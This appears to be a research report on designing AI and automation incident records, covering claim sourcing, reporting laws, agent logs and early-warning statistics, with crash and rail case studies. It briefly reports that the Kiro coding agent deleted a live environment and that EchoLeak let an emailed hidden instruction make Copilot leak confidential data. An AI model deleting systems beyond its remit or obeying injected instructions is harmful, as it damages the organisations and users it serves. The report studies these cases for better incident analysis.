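In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found that neither the AI Incident Database (AIID) nor the AIAAIC Repository had a field for an incident's causes or severity. They proposed 30 fields, including cause and severity, but their cause field has no source or date of its own. If an editor replaced "Autopilot" with "driver", a reader could not tell who had made either claim, or when.

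*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, so a record can list several. The best model for keeping old versions is the crash reporting system run by NHTSA, the US car safety regulator. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company cannot edit a submitted report. It has to file a complete new version, and the system keeps an audit trail.

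The table combines these ideas with lessons from the accidents. "Inference" marks the parts that rest on the accidents alone.

| Part of the record | Case that shows the need for it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed actions, separate from causes | The Circle Line log led to the faulty train because it gave times, places and directions | Inference |
| Source, date and evidence for every claim | In Katy, news reports turned the driver's claim into the authorities' claim | Partly published: NHTSA has fields for the source and available data, but not for each claim |
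| The source's interest | Boeing's statement after the Lion Air crash was mostly accurate but left out its own software | Inference |
| Several causes at once | At Santiago, a driver braked late and nothing else slowed the train | Published: Agarwal and Nene, Ezell and colleagues |
| "Undetermined", with a reason | Nobody has established why the Katy driver pressed the accelerator | Partly published: NHTSA requires a reason for any unanswered question |
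| Old claims marked "superseded", not deleted | People who remember the empty driver's seat in Spring need to find the correction | Partly published: NHTSA keeps old versions of whole reports |
| Review after an official report | The AIID's Spring record still lacked the NTSB's findings years later | Partly published: NHTSA requires updates when a company learns something important |
| Review on a fixed date | The OECD's Katy entry was still wrong after four months | Inference |

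Observed actions need sources too. Covering Katy, a local news site, reported that Martha Avila died at the scene, while ABC News reported that she died in hospital after an airlift. Covering Katy also said that Tesla gave its explanation four days after the crash, but the company posted it after three. Neither discrepancy affects the cause, but an editor could not resolve them if the record listed facts without their sources.

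The interest field should state a plain fact, such as "makes the car" or "faces criminal charges", and leave out motives. A recorded interest should not automatically lower the claim's standing, since Tesla was right about the pedal.

The fixed review date is the part most open to challenge, because NHTSA has dropped a similar rule that required companies to update their reports at set intervals even if they had nothing new to add. Dropping it made sense for companies, because they know when they have learned something. A database editor usually finds out only by looking, so set dates are still useful there. Reviews after two months, one year and two years would suit the NTSB's usual timetable, and the first would have caught its preliminary report on Katy.

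### The Katy crash in three versions

Here is how the record would have changed in the first month.

| | Version 1, 19–20 June 2026 | Version 2, 22 June | Version 3, 15 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The driver, through the constable's office and, the next day, the sheriff's office | Tesla's head of AI, on X | The NTSB's preliminary report |
| Interest | Was at the wheel and could face charges | Makes the car and its software | Independent agency; Tesla and the sheriff's office are parties |
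| Evidence | His own account | Figures from the car, without the underlying data | Data recovered from the car; security video |
| Driver assistance | On | Overridden by the driver | Engaged, then overridden by the driver |
| Accelerator | Not mentioned | 100%, and still pressed after the crash | 100% |
| Speed | Not mentioned | 73 mph | More than 70 mph |
| Cause of the crash | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
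| Status of earlier claims | None | Version 1 disputed | Use of driver assistance confirmed; the suggestion that it controlled the speed superseded; Tesla's claim of an override confirmed |

The place, the death and the damage to the house are the same in every version. The cause is also unchanged, because the NTSB is still investigating all aspects of the crash. The versions differ mostly in their account of the accelerator and in how well the evidence supports that account.

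An editor would have to split the driver's account into separate claims rather than mark all of it "superseded". The driver was right that he had been using the software, and his claim that he passed out is still unresolved.

According to court records described in FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*, the car signalled left and the steering wheel began to turn left. Then the accelerator went down, the wheel started turning right, and the car headed for the house. The article does not say whether the driver or the software turned the wheel to the right. The database can record the turn to the right now and add who or what caused it once that is known.

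The source field would have prevented a small but important error about who said the system was engaged. NE Herald (2026) quotes the sheriff's office: "Butler stated he was operating with an automated driving assistance system engaged". TechSpot also attributed the claim to him. But ABC News had presented it as the office's own statement, and Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) later wrote that local authorities had initially reported that the system was engaged. By then, readers could easily think that the police had checked the car and got it wrong. It would be more accurate to list the source as "Driver, through the sheriff's office".

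The record should also include the lawsuit by Avila's family as a fourth claim. The pedal reading does not rule out what *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) describes as defective driver-assistance design. If the database had only one cause field, an editor would have to choose between the driver and the design before any investigator had.

### Two rules for what companies must report

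Many events enter databases through news stories, but laws can also require companies to report them. NHTSA's order requires reports of crashes in which automation was on shortly beforehand, whereas Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires them when the AI system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it.

| | NHTSA's standing order | Article 73 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers and operators named in the order, 106 of them in May 2026 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a category the Act defines |
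| Link to the system | Engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one |
| Most serious harms | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist; for automated driving systems, also a tow-away | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
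| Deadline | Five calendar days after the company has notice of the crash | As soon as the provider establishes the link or its likelihood, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Incomplete information | The company reports what it has and updates it by the 15th of the month after learning something important | The provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later |
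| Dates | Current version in force since 16 June 2025, and due to run until April 2028 | Original application date of 2 August 2026, with a proposed delay for high-risk systems |

NHTSA also requires monthly reports on less serious crashes of cars with automated driving systems. These cover crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000, and crashes with less damage if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. NHTSA requires no monthly reports for driver assistance systems.

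According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the 30-second window allows for the time needed to transfer control between the car and the driver, and for drivers who are confused about which of them has it. "Engaged" includes a failed attempt to switch the system on. A company has notice of a crash as soon as it learns of an allegation from any source, including a news story or lawsuit. Some commenters wanted NHTSA to add independent verification, but it refused because checking would delay reports that it wants while the evidence is fresh. NHTSA is keeping the order as it is and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

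In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 depends on those rules to define which systems are high-risk, so postponing them would in practice postpone the reporting duty too. A provider should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to its system.

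Article 73 would not cover most of the accidents in this report even if they happened in Europe today. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and trains largely to their own safety laws, and it excludes military systems. The comparison still shows what happens when a reporting rule depends on cause.

The Katy crash met NHTSA's test regardless of who was to blame, because the software was engaged and the driver overrode it within seconds of the crash. Tesla knew about the crash by 22 June at the latest, so its report was due by 27 June. Under a rule like Article 73, the company would first have asked whether its system was reasonably likely to have caused the death. Tesla was publicly blaming the driver three days after the crash, so it could have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report. A company's own first account can therefore keep an event out of the official record, just as "user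 error" might have kept the Kiro outage out of the AI incident databases.

The AI Act reduces this risk for deaths by requiring a report even if a causal link is only suspected. Providers must also tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Both protections are sensible, but the provider still makes the first judgment about its own product.

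NHTSA's rule has drawbacks. It includes crashes in which the automation did nothing wrong, and it depends on companies describing their systems correctly. NHTSA found that some had reported driver assistance systems as automated driving systems, and others had done the reverse. A broad reporting requirement also doesn't ensure that companies report honestly. Cruise sent NHTSA a report but left out the dragging.

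The rule is also hard to extend beyond vehicles. A car's software is on or off at a given second, whereas a recruitment system may affect an applicant weeks after it produces a score, so the EU has a fair reason to use a causal test in a law that covers many industries. But AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers or other tools) are more like cars in this respect. Regulators could require companies to report any serious outage in which an agent had changed the affected system within the previous day. That would have covered Kiro's deletion without anyone first deciding whether Amazon or its employees were right about the cause. The one-day limit is only an illustration, and regulators would need data on how quickly such failures appear.

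### What the OECD framework asks for

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, only some of them mandatory, cover the incident and its harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and the task the system was performing. The framework is meant to let governments collect comparable information while keeping their own laws.

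A shared list would help in cases such as the Kiro outage, where two databases differed even on the number of outages. Readers could not tell from the list alone whether an answer was still current, so each answer about cause would also need a source and a date.

The OECD's definition of an incident also requires a judgment about cause. As Ezell and colleagues quote it, the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system must directly or indirectly lead to harm. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. On a strict reading, nobody can yet say whether Katy was an AI incident. A database could accept an event when there is credible evidence that an AI system was in use, and mark the system's role as undetermined. It could later change that field without removing the record.

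### The logs an investigator needs for an AI agent

A car's pedal reading is easy to interpret compared with the records of an AI agent, which may read emails, run commands and use several tools before something goes wrong. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three kinds:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
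- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as an unclear request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page containing hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

In the Kiro outage, the excessive permissions would be a contextual factor, and choosing to delete the environment might be a cognitive error. Missing safeguards in Kiro's software would be a system factor. One record could then include both Amazon's explanation and its employees'.

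To find out which factors mattered, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and tool records. The logs should include the user's request, the agent's standing instructions, any outside material it read, its written reasoning, its outputs and actions, and the time of each step. The documentation should include the exact version of the system and what had recently changed. The tool records should include what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and what errors it returned.

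For Kiro, the most useful entries would be the engineer's request and the commands that followed. If the engineer asked for a small repair and Kiro deleted the environment instead, "user error" leaves out the decisive action. Amazon's account is much stronger if the engineer asked Kiro to delete and rebuild everything.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what cannot be learned without such logs. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public information does not show whether Copilot failed to recognise that the instructions came from an outsider, or recognised this and followed them anyway. These failures need different repairs, and Microsoft's logs and reasoning traces might show which one occurred.

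An agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. An editor should therefore record the text as an observation and treat the explanation in it as a claim, like a driver's statement. The commands the agent ran are better evidence of what it did.

Ezell and colleagues would make only part of this public. By default, a report would contain the exact version, basic information about the tools, links to public documentation, and logs with sensitive details removed. Developers would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request, so the retention period matters a great deal. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Newspapers reported the Kiro outage about two months after it happened, so under a 30-day rule the logs would have been gone unless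 somebody had already decided to keep them. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention for riskier work, such as tasks involving money. Logs from agents with permission to delete live systems should probably be kept longer too.

### Editors' time, confidential logs and lawsuits

Editors would do most of this work, and the AIID has few of them. NHTSA's figures suggest that the updates, at least, could be manageable. NHTSA estimates that a report takes a company about two hours, and that companies may need to update 9% of their five-day reports on driver assistance systems and 4% of those on automated driving systems. It expects updates to take up only about 5% of the hours companies spend on the whole scheme.

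Each update would take editors longer, because they have to search for information that a company already has. The percentages may also be low partly because companies do not look hard for facts that contradict their first reports. Even so, most records would probably never need more than one or two claims. A small database could use the full design only where people dispute the cause or an official investigation is open. Software could check the investigators' websites and alert an editor to new reports, and the editor would still decide what each report changed.

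Even when a log is confidential, the database can record that it exists, who holds it and who has read it. In July, for example, the Katy record could have shown that county investigators and the NTSB had examined the car's data, and that the Avila family's lawyers still wanted to analyse it themselves. Readers would then know how many independent parties had checked the pedal reading.

NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. The narrative is the most useful part of a report because it is where a company would explain what happened. The public version can show that the system was engaged, with that explanation removed.

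Legal exposure is a more serious problem. A record that keeps superseded claims also keeps false accusations, and attributing an accusation to the police does not always protect the publisher. In English law, for example, a person who repeats a libel can be liable as if they had made it. A database can reduce the harm by showing the latest official finding first, placing superseded claims below it and leaving out the names of private individuals. The rule against deleting claims also needs an exception for those a court has found defamatory, and the database should note each removal.

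Companies worry that a frank early report could help somebody sue them, and this will always discourage voluntary reporting. A legal duty gives them a reason to report anyway, since NHTSA can seek penalties from companies that fail to report on time, fully or truthfully. Those penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### False precision in cause fields

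A database's cause field can make a guess look like an established fact. Agarwal and Nene sort failures in critical digital infrastructure into four categories: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related AI errors. Their examples of AI misconfiguration include both "misconfigured resource settings" and "faulty automation". Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on something close to misconfigured settings, while its employees blamed something close to faulty automation. Because both explanations fit the same category, an editor could confidently choose "AI misconfiguration" and leave no record of the dispute.

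More detailed categories would help only when the evidence supports them. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database might classify both as collisions involving the same kind of technical failure. Recording the braking and the misidentified stop sign as observations would preserve the difference even if nobody could explain either failure. For the same reason, a record should not divide the cause into percentages unless they are a court's division of legal responsibility, as in the Key Largo verdict, and are labeled that way.

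"Undetermined" can also mislead if editors use it too freely. A company could keep a cause "in dispute" for years by continuing to deny it, and a cautious editor might leave the field unchanged long after good evidence had appeared. Each use of the value therefore needs a reason and a review date, such as "NTSB investigation open; check in June 2027". Once an independent investigator has published a finding, the record should state it alongside any serious objections. The record of the second 737 MAX crash would include the Ethiopian investigators' probable cause and the American and French criticism. For Spring, an editor can simply write that the NTSB found a drunk driver at the wheel.

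## What wrong causes do to early-warning signals

An early-warning signal is a pattern in reports of small failures or near misses that points to a hazard before it kills anyone. Counting reports is one of the main ways to find such a hazard. A wrong cause in one report misleads whoever reads it, but the same wrong cause in many reports also misleads people who only count them. The signal can disappear because people attribute the failures to something else, or because there are so many reports that nobody looks at them.

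### The track circuit that lost a train

At 4:58 p.m. on 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the moving train's operator. Metro had an automatic control system to keep trains apart, but the system had failed to detect almost every train at that spot for five days, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

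The system divides the track into about 3,000 circuits. In each one, a transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver. A train's wheels divert the signal, so when the receiver gets nothing, the system treats the circuit as occupied and slows or stops the trains behind. At Fort Totten, the transmitter's electronics produced a stray signal that reached the receiver through the equipment racks instead of the rails. It resembled the real signal so closely that the system treated the circuit as empty even with a train on it.

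The circuit began failing to detect trains on 17 June, after a crew replaced one of its parts and increased the transmitter's power. A train on a circuit that appears empty gets no speed command, so it brakes. For five days, trains moved fast enough to coast into the next circuit, where the system detected them again. Investigators found no record of any operator reporting the problem. On 22 June, a train following close behind another entered the faulty circuit at only about 25 mph and stopped inside it. The system then commanded the train behind it to travel at 55 mph.

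Software in Metro's control centre did raise alarms about the circuit, but each week it produced about 3,000 alarms for circuits that appeared empty when they should have been occupied, and about 5,000 for circuits that appeared occupied with no train there. That is about one alarm every 75 seconds. Metro classed them as minor, so the software deleted any that nobody had acknowledged within 60 seconds. The NTSB concluded that this volume would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers.

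It would be a mistake to blame the controllers for disregarding the alarms. It was unclear what Metro expected them to do about an alarm, and the symbol on their screens returned to normal whenever the circuit seemed to recover. About 100 circuits produced most of the alarms, so repairing those first would have made alarms from the other circuits much easier to notice.

### The near-collisions of 2005

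Metro had seen this kind of failure before. On 7 June 2005, a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect a stopped train, and the operator of the next train had to brake, stopping about 50 feet behind it. When the second train moved into the same circuit, it also went undetected, and a third train stopped about 20 feet behind it. The first operator to brake reported a problem with speed commands. The more serious problem, the failure to detect trains, was discovered only because an engineer working on a different fault overheard someone mention the emergency braking and asked for the data.

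Metro's engineers soon found that the Rosslyn circuit had failed to detect the trains, but they didn't establish why. They thought the most likely cause was a short between two cables, though they found no damage, and they replaced the whole circuit. One engineer kept the old electronics in his office. Investigators had them tested in 2009 and found a stray signal similar to the one at Fort Totten. Metro's records showed that the circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least October 1988, the earliest date with data.

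The cable theory made the fault look local, because a short affects one circuit, whereas a weakness in widely used electronics can affect circuits anywhere on the network. After the 2009 collision, Metro tested all its circuits and found 82 with stray signals in both the transmitter and the receiver. Some technicians had suspected instead that parts from two manufacturers did not work well together. All 82 circuits used only one manufacturer's parts, so a search for circuits with mixed parts would have missed them.

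The engineers had nevertheless devised two good checks that did not depend on knowing the cause. One was a program that looked for circuits that had failed to detect a train. The other was a test in the middle of the circuit, whereas the old procedure tested only near one end. The NTSB found that the new test would have exposed the Fort Totten fault, but none of the five technicians and one supervisor it interviewed knew about it. Metro's managers said staff ran the program at least monthly, but the managers could not produce any records of this. Even a monthly check might have missed a fault that lasted five days.

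### The proportional reporting ratio

Metro's program looked for a kind of failure its engineers already knew about. Drug regulators often have to find side effects nobody has thought to look for. One of their methods is the proportional reporting ratio, which Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) define in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* as the proportion of reports on one drug that mention a given outcome, divided by the corresponding proportion for other drugs. The European Medicines Agency uses it to screen its database of suspected side effects.

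The same calculation works for faults in machines:

ratio = (a ÷ all reports on this system) ÷ (c ÷ all reports on the comparison systems)

Here *a* is the number of reports on this system that name the fault, and *c* is the number of reports on the comparison systems that name it. A ratio of 1 means the fault appears in the same share of reports in both groups.

The figures in this table are invented. They show what happens when somebody enters the wrong cause in eight reports.

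| Invented case | Software faults, this system | Software faults, other systems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 real software faults, coded correctly | 12 of 100 | 40 of 1,000 | 3 |
| The same 12, with 8 coded as operator error | 4 of 100 | 40 of 1,000 | 1 |
| 4 real software faults, coded correctly | 4 of 100 | 40 of 1,000 | 1 |
| The same 4, plus 8 operator errors coded as software faults | 12 of 100 | 40 of 1,000 | 3 |

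In the second row, a real signal has disappeared, and in the fourth there is a false alarm. An analyst who sees only the totals cannot tell the first row from the fourth, or the second from the third.

Fewer than eight errors are enough to lose the signal. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of these methods, gives a common rule that requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a result of at least 4 on a chi-square test, which checks whether chance could easily explain the difference. The first row passes with a chi-square of about 11. If four of the 12 reports are filed under operator error, the ratio is still 2, but chi-square drops to about 2.6 and the system no longer passes.

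Errors that affect every system equally distort the ratio less. Suppose two-thirds of all software faults are recorded as operator error, on this system and on the others. The counts fall to 4 of 100 and about 13 of 1,000, and the ratio stays close to 3. But chi-square falls below 4 because so few software-fault reports are left, so the rule would still miss the fault.

Even with perfect coding, the ratio does not measure risk, because it compares reports with other reports, not with how much people use each product. The review treats it as a first screening step, after which someone has to read the reports individually. Reading them would catch some coding errors, but not those that arise when a report repeats a mistaken first account.

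### Toyota and the effect of publicity

In August 2009, a runaway Lexus crashed near San Diego, killing a highway patrol officer and three members of his family. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, announced recalls over floor mats that October and sticking pedals in January 2010. Congress held seven hearings, and some witnesses suspected the electronic throttle, which connects the pedal to the engine with signals instead of a mechanical link.

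According to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), 71% of the complaints the agency charted about unintended acceleration in Toyotas over the previous decade arrived after the October 2009 recall, and 43% arrived in February and March 2010 alone. Drivers normally filed most complaints within a month of the incident, but in early 2010 a quarter of those about unintended acceleration concerned incidents more than a year old.

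Reports of deaths rose even more abruptly. In nearly ten years before the recall, NHTSA had received 11 complaints about fatal crashes that allegedly involved unintended acceleration in Toyotas. In the next five months it received 39. By the end of 2010 the total was 75, of which 22 involved cars without an electronic throttle. Only 21 of the 75 specifically alleged unintended acceleration. Some came from relatives looking for a reason for a crash years earlier.

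NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) shows that complaints about all manufacturers rose immediately after media attention to Toyota. An analyst calculating a reporting ratio in March 2010 would therefore have been comparing an inflated count for Toyota with an inflated count for other carmakers.

The late complaints could still have been right. Someone who had blamed themselves for a crash in 2007 had good reason to reconsider once Toyota recalled millions of cars. Publicity can bring out real cases that people had misunderstood or never reported, which helps find a defect, but it makes the date and number of complaints a poor guide to whether the defect is getting worse.

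NHTSA also found its own cause codes too unreliable to identify cases of unintended acceleration. Each code named a component, usually chosen by the person complaining. The agency instead searched more than 400,000 complaints for keywords, and its staff read the 19,269 that matched. They identified 3,054 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas.

### NASA's reassurance and the Oklahoma verdict

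At NHTSA's request, NASA spent most of 2010 examining the electronic throttle. It found no electronic cause for the large throttle openings that drivers described. Two faults could in theory combine to cause unintended acceleration, but NASA found no evidence that this had happened on the road.

NHTSA also inspected 58 cars from recent crashes. Forty of the crashes involved unintended acceleration and had usable recorder data. The agency attributed one to a floor mat and the other 39 to drivers who had most likely pressed the accelerator by mistake. In 29 of those 39, the recorder showed no braking. The agency had checked the recorders against independent instruments on a test track, so their data is strong evidence about those crashes. However, 39 crashes cannot rule out a rare software fault.

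In October 2013, however, an Oklahoma jury found that electronic defects had made a 2005 Camry accelerate and that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). The car's crash in 2007 had killed Barbara Schwarz and injured the driver, Jean Bookout.

Michael Barr, the plaintiffs' software expert, had studied Toyota's code with his team for about 18 months. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the trial, he argued that NASA had worked from wrong information. NASA believed that the main processor's memory could correct certain errors, but he found no such protection. Toyota had told NASA that an important area of memory was at most 41% full, but he calculated 94%. An overflow there could corrupt other data and stop one of the car's 24 software tasks. In vehicle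 tests, stopping a particular task left the throttle stuck open. If the driver was already braking when this happened, the car's safeguards did not act until the driver's foot came completely off the brake.

Lawyers suing Toyota had hired him, as he explained in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). He also conceded that he could not identify with certainty which defect caused the Oklahoma crash, because restarting the car erased the evidence. Toyota strongly disagreed with the verdict but settled before the jury could award punitive damages. The company had won three earlier jury trials, but none involved this software argument, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013).

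These findings conflict less than they seem to. Barr showed that one model's software could fail dangerously, and NHTSA showed that drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal in 39 crashes. Most of the complaints probably did involve pedals, feet or floor mats. But if Barr was right about what NASA had been missing, NASA was more reassuring about the software than its information justified. Investigators could also easily record a software fault as driver error if the fault disappeared when the car restarted.

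Toyota's public statements also made the complaints harder to interpret. In late 2009 the company said its floor mat recall had "addressed" the "root cause". According to a Department of Justice statement of facts, Toyota's internal tests had shown that some cars outside the recall were just as likely to trap the pedal, and weeks earlier its staff had taken steps to hide the sticking pedals from the regulator. Anyone who believed the company would have looked for another explanation when the owner of a car outside the recall complained about it.

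### Counting events before causes

The simplest protection against a wrong cause is to count events before anyone decides why they happened. Metro's program did this by flagging any circuit that appeared empty less than three seconds after the next one became occupied, because a four-car train could not have left the first circuit that quickly. The rule works equally well whether the problem is a cable, a stray signal or something nobody has thought of. The Circle Line log was useful for the same reason.

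Suppose the 12 reports in the invented example and the 40 reports on other systems all describe a machine moving without a command. The ratio then stays at 3 even if somebody later attributes eight of the 12 to operators. The analyst still doesn't know the cause but knows which system to investigate.

Observations can be wrong too. Many people who complained about Toyotas said the brakes had not worked, but NHTSA thought most of them had been pressing the accelerator. A database should therefore record "driver reports braking" separately from "recorder shows braking". Someone also has to choose which events to count, and a new kind of failure may not fit any category on the form.

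Rerunning the counts whenever a recorded cause changes would restore the lost signal in the second row of the table. This is easy if the database stores each cause as a dated claim, but many corrections arrive late or never. Corrections can also introduce a new bias if investigators concentrate on one famous product and leave the mistakes in its competitors' records.

Instead of waiting for corrections, an analyst can calculate the ratio twice, once counting all eight disputed causes as software faults and once counting none. In the example, the ratio lies between 1 and 3, which is a wide enough range to be a good reason to read those eight reports first.

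### Exposure and the SORT framework

Reports about a system can also increase just because more people use it. To tell whether the system is becoming more dangerous, an analyst needs to know the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for classifying trends in harm called SORT, which stands for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The analyst fills in the question "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" and then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. When exposure is rising, the trend is "escalating" if harm per exposure is also rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is falling, the trend is "concentrating" if harm per exposure is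 rising and "receding" if it is also falling. If the evidence is too weak, the trend is "unclassifiable".

Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The risk event was a chatbot encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two for 2024 to 12 for 2025. But they estimated that such conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million, and harmful ones from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%, even though many more people were affected. They classified the trend as mitigating, with a probability of only 59%.

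The caution is justified because the estimates depend heavily on figures OpenAI published about its own users and models, which the analysts applied to other companies' chatbots. A company's account of its own product can therefore affect the statistics as well as the explanation of a single accident.

SORT helps with wrong causes only if the definition of the risk event does not include a cause. The Katy crash would be included in the answer to "Among trips with driver assistance engaged, how many end in a crash each year?" whatever the NTSB decides about its cause. Asking "How many crashes does driver assistance cause?" would bring back the problem of coding each crash's cause.

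Publicity is harder to correct for because comparing two periods cancels out a reporting bias only if the bias stays the same. The Toyota complaints show how suddenly it can change. The method also misses a rise and fall within one period. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it will not identify new ways in which harm arises, so it is better suited to following known hazards and would not have found the stray signal at Fort Totten.

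### Near misses as data

Serious accidents are too rare to reveal most patterns in time, so near misses are valuable. The AI Incident Database accepts them because its definition of an incident includes "near harm". In 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, by McGregor, Paeth and Lam, added two more categories. An "issue" is an alleged harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected. A "variant" is an incident that shares a known incident's causative factors and AI systems and involves similar harms.

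Variants could help editors group small failures of one system, but the definition of a variant requires editors to know the cause. Under a similar rule, Metro would have had no reason to group a supposed cable fault at Rosslyn with a stray signal at Fort Totten. Recording both as "system failed to detect a stopped train" would have connected them.

People also have to notice a near miss and be willing to report it. For five days at Fort Totten, trains briefly lost their speed commands and kept going, which probably didn't seem worth reporting. Metro's safety presentations defined a preventable accident as one in which an employee had failed to do everything reasonably expected, and the NTSB thought Metro placed much of the blame on frontline staff. Operators who expect to be blamed have a reason not to report near misses.

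Managers can also draw the wrong lesson from a reported near miss. At Rosslyn, two alert operators stopped their trains, which could suggest that people were a reliable backup for the control system. The FAA similarly relied on pilots between the two 737 MAX crashes. The operator at Fort Totten also applied her emergency brake, but the stopped train came into full view too late for her to avoid hitting it.
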